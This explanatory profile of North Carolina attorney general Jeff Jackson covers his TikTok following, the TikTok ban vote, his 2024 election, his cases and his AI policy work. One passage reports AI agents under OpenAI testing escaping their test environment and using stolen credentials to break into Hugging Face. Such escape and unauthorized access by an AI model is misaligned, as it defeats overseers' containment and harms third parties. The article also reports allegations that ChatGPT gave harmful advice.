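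Pirate Wires made a more damaging criticism, about money. Jackson had told viewers that he took no corporate donations and owned no individual stocks. He did refuse money from corporate political action committees (PACs), but he accepted $5,000 from a PAC that had received $7,500 from a TikTok lobbyist. He took another $5,000 from Digidems, a group funded largely by two Silicon Valley investors who had helped arrange the bank rescue. He had also made between $57,000 and $120,000 trading cryptocurrency in 2021. He sold more on January 29, 2023, nine days after a video in which he went through his family's finances without mentioning cryptocurrency.

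The publication itself called none of this damning or unusual for a member of Congress. It also complained that he had left out his years at a law firm, where it said he earned a six-figure salary. That complaint is weaker, because he was describing his family's current income and no longer worked there. The cryptocurrency is harder to excuse, because he had used owning no stocks to show that he could not profit from inside information, and a congressman can profit from inside information about other assets too.

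### The evidence from 51,680 videos

One congressman's popularity shows that calm can attract attention, but not that it usually does. Biswas, Javadian Sabet and Lin (2025) studied a much larger sample in *Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election*. They started with people who had posted at least three videos with election hashtags in early 2024, then added the makers of videos those people had liked, and repeated the process. This gave them 51,680 political videos by 15,344 users, posted between January 1 and the November election.

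They used software to transcribe the speech and a language model to label the transcripts as Republican, Democratic or nonpartisan. Another program scored each video for toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language likely to drive people out of a discussion. People checked samples of the results by hand.

Partisan videos had about 2.2 times the median views and interactions (likes, comments and shares) of nonpartisan ones. This comparison doesn't adjust for other differences between partisan accounts and the rest, and there may be many. After adjusting for the author, music, day of posting and number of views, Biswas and colleagues found that toxic videos drew 2.3 percent more interactions. That is about 17 more for the median Democratic video, which had 739.

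This is evidence against the idea that politicians have to be angry to succeed online. A 2.3 percent advantage is tiny compared with the gap between Jackson's audience and almost any other congressman's. However, the estimate adjusts for views, so it describes how people react to a toxic video they have already seen. Outrage may still help a video reach them. The study also shows associations rather than causes, and a video without insults is not necessarily a calm explanation.

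The larger gap, between partisan and nonpartisan videos, fits Jackson less well, because he usually kept his party out of his videos. Videos with hedging phrases such as "I think" or "maybe" drew 1.6 percent fewer interactions, which may help to explain his success, since his sentences tend to be short, flat and certain. That style is pleasant to listen to, but it also made the promise about deposits sound firmer than it was.

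### Who was watching

In June 2023 Jackson had 2.2 million followers on TikTok and represented about 760,000 people. Even if every resident of his district had followed him, almost two-thirds of his followers would have lived elsewhere and had no vote in his elections.

That spring, *Meet the Press* asked Jackson why he did not delete TikTok, given the risk of Chinese surveillance. According to the Cato Institute, he claimed that nearly a third of his constituents followed him there, a figure the institute called "paradigm-shattering."

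Jackson's claim that a third of his district followed him on TikTok is probably wrong. A third of the district is about 250,000 people. TikTok had about 170 million American users, or half the population, and at that rate the district had about 380,000. Two-thirds of them would have had to follow him. He may have been counting people who had seen a video, or his followers across all platforms, either of which would be more plausible.

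The *Times* credited Jackson's videos with helping him become attorney general in 2024. But followers do not reliably turn into votes. In a 2025 Democratic primary for a House seat in Arizona, Deja Foxx had nearly 400,000 TikTok followers and lost by 40 points to Adelita Grijalva, whose teenage daughter ran an account with about a thousand, according to Michigan Public's *Democrats will 'either adapt or die'*. Grijalva's late father had held the seat, which gave her other advantages.

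### The TikTok vote

On March 13, 2024, the House voted 352–65 for a bill that gave ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, about six months to sell the app or face a U.S. ban. Jackson voted yes, saying in a statement that he wanted TikTok to keep operating but not to belong to an adversarial government (Harrison, *TikTok user Jeff Jackson votes in favor of ban*). Dan Bishop, his Republican opponent for attorney general, had mocked him as a "Chinese social media star" but voted no because he thought a ban would violate the First Amendment.

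In his first video about the vote, Jackson warned of "a serious concern" that the Chinese government could influence what people saw in their feeds, according to the Daily Dot. Many viewers called him a hypocrite and urged each other to unfollow him. He lost more than 100,000 followers that day and over 200,000 within about a week, TIME reported, citing the analytics site Social Blade. Quartz reported that he deleted the video.

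That Saturday he posted another video, admitting that he had not handled the situation well "from top to bottom." He said he would be upset too if he were in his viewers' place. WFAE pointed out that he was apologizing for how he had handled the vote, not for the vote itself. He said that briefings on the app had been "genuinely alarming," and that he supported a sale but disliked the part of the bill that threatened a ban.

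His position had changed less than his critics thought. A year earlier he had told his audience about a Chinese law that could force TikTok to hand over their data secretly, and he had hoped for privacy rules covering every platform. Some of the angry commenters in 2024 wanted the same. His mistake was voting to threaten TikTok with a ban before explaining why, when his appeal rested on telling people what was going on.

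The damage was limited. He had about 2.5 million followers before the vote, so he lost roughly 8 percent of them. In August 2025 he still had more than two million on TikTok and almost a million on Instagram, the most of any state attorney general, according to the *Times* article.

In his apology Jackson also put the chance of a ban at "practically zero." Congress passed a revised version of the bill the next month, with more time for a sale, and President Biden signed it on April 24, 2024. The Supreme Court upheld the law on January 17, 2025, and TikTok shut down for its American users late the next day. It came back within about 14 hours, after Donald Trump promised not to enforce the ban, but stayed out of Apple's and Google's app stores until February. Trump then postponed enforcement repeatedly. Jackson's estimate was far too confident, since the ban did take effect briefly, but he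 was right that politics would keep the app alive. In January 2026 a new company with mostly non-Chinese owners took over TikTok's American operation, and ByteDance kept just under 20 percent.

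## How did he become attorney general, and what has he done in the office?

The map under which Jackson was elected to Congress was used only in 2022. Republicans won a majority on the North Carolina Supreme Court that November, and the following April the new majority ruled that state courts could not strike down districts for favoring a party. The governor cannot veto redistricting plans, so the General Assembly could draw the lines it wanted. It passed a new congressional map on October 25, 2023. North Carolina elected seven Democrats and seven Republicans to the US House in 2022, and four Democrats and ten Republicans in 2024.

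The new map removed much of Charlotte from Jackson's 14th district and added Republican counties to the west. Tim Moore, Speaker of the state House that approved the map, won the seat. Jackson would probably have lost there. In the 2024 election for attorney general, voters in the new 14th preferred his Republican opponent by 54 percent to 46, even as he won statewide.

The day after the map passed, Jackson announced he would run for attorney general, since Josh Stein was leaving the post to run for governor. He called the new map political corruption and promised to fight corruption as attorney general. But an attorney general cannot undo a map that the courts allow, and state law now bars him from arguing that a map is unconstitutional.

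### The 2024 election

Jackson won the Democratic primary on March 5, 2024, with 54.8 percent of the vote. Satana Deberry, the district attorney of Durham County, received 33.1 percent, and Tim Dunn, a lawyer, received 12.1 percent. Unlike Jackson, Deberry had run a prosecutor's office.

His Republican opponent, Dan Bishop, also a sitting congressman, promised to restore law and order and portrayed Jackson as soft on crime. Jackson answered that he had been a prosecutor and Bishop, a business litigator, had not. He also brought up House Bill 2, the bathroom law, which Bishop had sponsored as a state legislator. Both men talked about crime more than the job justifies, since the office rarely prosecutes ordinary crimes.

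Jackson won by 2,874,960 votes to 2,715,411, or 51.43 percent to 48.57. His margin was 159,549 votes in a state that Donald Trump carried by about 183,000.

Any effect of his fame is hard to see in those numbers. Stein won the governorship with 54.9 percent, but against Mark Robinson, whose campaign had collapsed in scandal. Mo Green, the Democrat elected to run the state's schools, got 51.1 percent, and Elaine Marshall, the secretary of state, got 51.0. Neither had a following close to Jackson's, but each had another advantage. Marshall had held her office since 1997, and Green's opponent had once called for Barack Obama's execution.

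Jackson did outperform some other Democrats. He ran almost four points ahead of Kamala Harris, and the Democrats who lost the races for treasurer, labor commissioner and insurance commissioner got only 47 or 48 percent. His share was also higher than the 50.1 percent Stein won in the 2020 race for attorney general. Fame may have helped him indirectly by attracting donations. He had raised $15.4 million by mid-October, compared with Bishop's $8.9 million. Even so, a SurveyUSA poll in late October showed him ahead by only two points, with 14 percent undecided.

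He left Congress on December 31, 2024, three days before his term ended, to take up the post.

### Priorities and cases

In a lecture described by Duke University's Sanford School, Jackson listed six missions: opioids, illegal robocalls, collusion over rents, public corruption, food assistance and fraudulent charities. His department has about 1,000 employees and 10,000 active cases, so most of its work proceeds without his direct involvement. Some of his best-known cases began under Stein.

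One of those is the case against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Stein and dozens of other attorneys general sued the company in 2023 over harm to young users. In August 2026 Meta settled with nearly every state for $18 billion and agreed to stronger child-safety measures, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). North Carolina's share is $490 million, Jackson told his newsletter subscribers in *Gasoline and wedding photos* (2026). The first $41 million has arrived. Jackson wants the money to go to young people, but the General Assembly will decide how to spend it.

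Jackson also inherited the case against RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents. Stein, the US Justice Department and the attorneys general of several other states sued the company in August 2024. They allege that competing landlords gave the software private data about their apartments and that it used the pooled data to help them all charge more. According to Jackson, landlords used the software to price roughly one in three one- and two-bedroom apartments in and around Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham. The judge denied RealPage's request to dismiss the state's case, which means that the alleged conduct could be illegal, but nobody has yet proved the allegations.

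His own department has brought other cases. It won a lawsuit against a wedding photography company that had cheated more than 200 couples. The judge ordered the owners to hand over the photos they still had, repay the couples and pay penalties, and banned them from the business. The department also sued the chemical company Brenntag over pollution from a site in Durham and obtained an order to stop the discharge and clean it up.

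Jackson's case against Dollar General is still open. State inspectors found nearly 400 pricing errors in ten stores. Jackson alleges that the chain often charges more at the register than the price on the shelf, and that its internal documents show it knew. The errors are a good reason to investigate, but the ten stores may not be typical of the more than 1,000 the chain has in the state.

Some settlements provide goods instead of money. In September 2026, a food bank in Elizabeth City received nearly 300,000 eggs from a settlement with three large egg producers accused of colluding to raise prices, according to the state Department of Justice (NCDOJ) release *Elizabeth City Food Bank Receives Nearly 300,000 Eggs Delivery* (2026).

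### Suing the Trump administration

Jackson told an audience at Duke that the job "has to be about defending people, not defending a party." He has still joined other Democratic attorneys general in many lawsuits against the Trump administration. In early 2025 these included challenges to its actions on birthright citizenship, a freeze on federal grants and cuts to medical research funding. That spring he stayed out of two lawsuits that most of his Democratic colleagues joined, one over the dismantling of the Department of Education and one over Trump's executive order on elections.

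He has usually sued when North Carolina stood to lose money or services. In June 2026 the state sued over new federal Medicaid rules that, he argued, could take coverage away from people with serious medical conditions (Bennett, 2026, *Jeff Jackson discusses North Carolina's Medicaid lawsuit in interview with WWAY*).

Tariffs fit this pattern less well. North Carolina was not among the twelve states that sued over them in April 2025. But in August 2026 Jackson joined 22 other attorneys general and the governors of Kentucky and Pennsylvania in a suit over tariffs on imports from 80 countries. It was a second lawsuit on the subject, according to Lee (2026), in *Jeff Jackson joins second lawsuit challenging federal tariffs*. Jackson argued that the tariffs exceeded the administration's legal authority and could cost a North Carolina household about $1,100 a year. The 2025 tariffs also raised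 prices, so harm to the state cannot fully explain his choices.

The case Jackson talks about most concerns the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps 1.4 million people in the state buy food. The administration planned to stop payments in November 2025 during a government shutdown, and Jackson and officials from other states sued. He calls the case a big win that made sure people had food over the Thanksgiving season.

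The states persuaded a federal judge in Boston that stopping the payments was probably illegal. But the order to pay full benefits came in a separate case that cities and nonprofits brought in Rhode Island, and the Supreme Court put that order on hold. Full payments resumed nationwide only after the shutdown ended on November 12. The lawsuits put pressure on the administration, but Jackson gives his own lawsuit too much credit.

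His second SNAP case arose because the Department of Agriculture wanted states to apply new eligibility rules in as little as 24 hours. North Carolina risked losing $425 million if it didn't comply. According to Jackson, the court agreed with the states that meeting that deadline was impossible.

### Limits from the General Assembly

Republican legislators restricted the attorney general's powers before Jackson took office. In December 2024 they overrode Governor Roy Cooper's veto of Senate Bill 382, nominally a hurricane relief bill, which bars the attorney general from arguing against the legislature's own laws. The ban does not cover federal policy, and in 2025 the state Senate passed Senate Bill 58 to stop the attorney general from challenging a president's executive orders in court. Its Republican supporters argued that Jackson should focus on North Carolina rather than national politics.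 The bill stalled in the House, and Jackson was still suing the administration in the summer of 2026.

Republicans elsewhere have been more supportive when the defendant is a company. In July 2026 ten Republican attorneys general, led by Ken Paxton of Texas, backed the state's lawsuit against the chemical companies Chemours and DuPont (Kokai, 2026, *Texas' Paxton leads GOP AGs supporting Jackson's Chemours suit*). Stein had filed that suit too. In the autumn of 2026 Jackson led a bipartisan group in asking for more security for Supreme Court justices (Lee, 2026, *Attorney General Jeff Jackson leads bipartisan group asking for more security*). He also led attorneys general from nearly every state in asking federal regulators for rules that would make robocalls easier to trace and block.

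By early December 2026 he had not announced a campaign for any other office.

### The AI Task Force

Jackson's work on artificial intelligence is mostly bipartisan, and in much of it he was one signer among dozens.

| Date | Action | Jackson's part |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Letter from 39 attorneys general against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation | Signed |
| November 13, 2025 | AI Task Force | Launched it with Derek Brown of Utah |
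| November 25, 2025 | Letter from 36 attorneys general against a similar ban | Led it with three others |
| June 2026 | Letter from 44 attorneys general against a federal online safety bill for children | Signed |
| September 2026 | Letter from 26 attorneys general asking Congress for AI safety rules | Signed |
| October 2026 | Lawsuits by at least eight states against OpenAI | Not among the states named |
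| November 2026 | Objection by 41 states and the District of Columbia to the sale of Character.AI's user data | Signed |

The task force, which he launched with Brown, a Republican, is the action most clearly his own. NCDOJ's *Attorneys General Jeff Jackson and Derek Brown Launch Nationwide Bipartisan AI Task Force* (2025) lists three aims: to identify new AI problems with the help of police and experts; to develop basic safeguards for AI developers to follow, especially to protect children; and to give attorneys general a permanent forum for coordinating their responses. The Attorney General Alliance, a bipartisan association that accepts corporate sponsorship, helps run it.

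Microsoft and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, joined as partners. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said attorneys general had a key role in making sure the technology earned people's trust. Microsoft's representative spoke of promoting innovation and protecting consumers. The announcement left open whether the companies would vote on the safeguards or only advise.

The safeguards would not be legally binding, because two attorneys general cannot write law for an industry. The announcement described them as steps developers "should follow," and *Utah, North Carolina AGs Launch Bipartisan AI Task Force*, a summary by the aggregator Particle.news, called them voluntary. The attorneys general have some indirect power, though, because a company that publicly promises a safeguard and then ignores it may be breaking state consumer protection laws against deceiving customers.

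There is no public sign that the task force has produced any safeguards. Ten months after the launch, Eastwood (2026) summarized a department release in *A.G. Jackson Urges Congress To Establish Federal AI Regulations*. He mentioned that Jackson co-led the task force, but the earlier work he listed concerned deepfakes, sexual images and the protection of children, and did not include a set of safeguards. The task force may still have been useful in private.

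### Who should regulate AI?

Jackson has mainly argued that Congress should not stop states from regulating AI before passing its own rules. He told Axios (2025) that when he was in the House, Republican leaders let it be known that they would block every AI bill, even narrow ones with support from both parties. He had some sympathy for small companies that would have to follow 50 sets of rules, but he thought the real alternative to state regulation was "the overwhelming likelihood of nothing."

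A provision in the 2025 federal budget bill would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Port City Daily's *AG Jackson cites deepfakes, rental price fixing in opposition to ban* (2025) reported that Jackson objected partly because of his rental price-fixing case, and that groups representing defendants in that case lobbied on the provision. The Senate removed the provision that July by 99 votes to 1, according to the law firm Cohen Seglias' summary, *Latest Developments in Efforts by State Attorneys General to Preserve Local Authority*.

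Supporters of a ban tried again in the autumn through a defense bill. Jackson, Brown and the attorneys general of New Hampshire and New York led the letter against it, according to NCDOJ's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition Opposing Potential Ban* (2025). Congress dropped the ban from the bill in December. The department credits the attorneys general with defeating the first ban, but the 99–1 vote against it suggests it had many other opponents, including Republican governors.

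Days after the second defeat, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. In NCDOJ's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Statement on AI Executive Order* (2025), Jackson objected that it "gets the sequence backward" by attacking state protections in the hope that Congress would act later. He accepted that overregulation has risks and offered to talk once Congress had passed a national framework. By June 2026 he was opposing a federal bill, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, because it would override stronger state laws, according to North Carolina Lawyers Weekly's *AG Jackson joins coalition urging Congress to reject federal children's online safety* (2026).

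The letter of September 2026 went further and asked Congress to regulate AI immediately. It responded to a July incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026), Jackson and 25 others wanted federal experts to oversee safety testing and the government to investigate incidents and publish its findings. Companies would have to let experienced leaders make critical safety decisions without pressure for profit. The signers also wanted international cooperation to slow AI's advance and prevent harmful superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. State laws would stay in force, and state officials could also enforce the federal rules.

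This is consistent with Jackson's earlier position, since he had always objected to federal rules that removed state rules without replacing them. The Republican attorneys general of Idaho, Kansas, Louisiana and several other states had signed the November 2025 letter defending state power, but Oklahoma's was the only Republican attorney general to sign the September letter. Brown, Jackson's partner on the task force, did not sign it.

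### Partners and defendants

On October 14, 2026, seven states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Iowa has also sued. They allege that ChatGPT harmed children, coached people to kill themselves and gave dangerous medical advice, and that the company misled the public about its safety testing. OpenAI replied that it had built in protections for children and would keep improving them. Fortune does not list North Carolina among the states that sued.

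This does not prove that the task force made Jackson lenient. Most states did not sue, and he had just signed a letter that used OpenAI's escaped agents as its main example of the danger. The task force's announcement does not give up his power to sue later. Still, he is now a partner of a company that other attorneys general accuse of deceiving the public, and the partnership would look worse if he decided not to sue the company and never explained why.

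The best reason to work with the companies is speed. They can change a product in weeks, and they know what they are about to release, which state consumer protection lawyers usually don't. The Meta case took almost three years, while children kept using Instagram. Common safeguards could also spare companies some of the patchwork of rules that Jackson admits is a burden.

But the companies gain a good deal even if the task force achieves nothing. They can point to their cooperation when legislators propose binding rules, and a company that helped write a weak standard can later defend itself by saying it met that standard. Earlier in 2025, Jackson had already demanded that Microsoft, Apple and Meta stop chatbots from having inappropriate conversations with children, and he could have kept making such demands without a partnership. So far the lawsuits have achieved more than the task force.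 The Meta case produced money and new protections that the company has agreed to, while the task force has produced nothing comparable.

Voluntary promises may not be enough in the bankruptcy of Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters. The company holds private conversations about users' mental health and relationships, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). It had restricted minors' access to some features, but a buyer could reverse that. A group of 40 attorneys general raised these concerns in a court filing on October 14. Lee (2026) reported in *Attorney General Jeff Jackson raises concerns about user data* that within a week Jackson had publicly raised his own concern about what would happen to users' private information.

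In late November, North Carolina joined other states in objecting to the sale of Character.AI users' data, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The attorneys general argued that the company had promised users it would never sell their data. According to Constantin's *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (2026), the chats of 2.1 million minors were due to be auctioned on December 1, and the only bidder the company had disclosed was a firm set up one day before it was selected.
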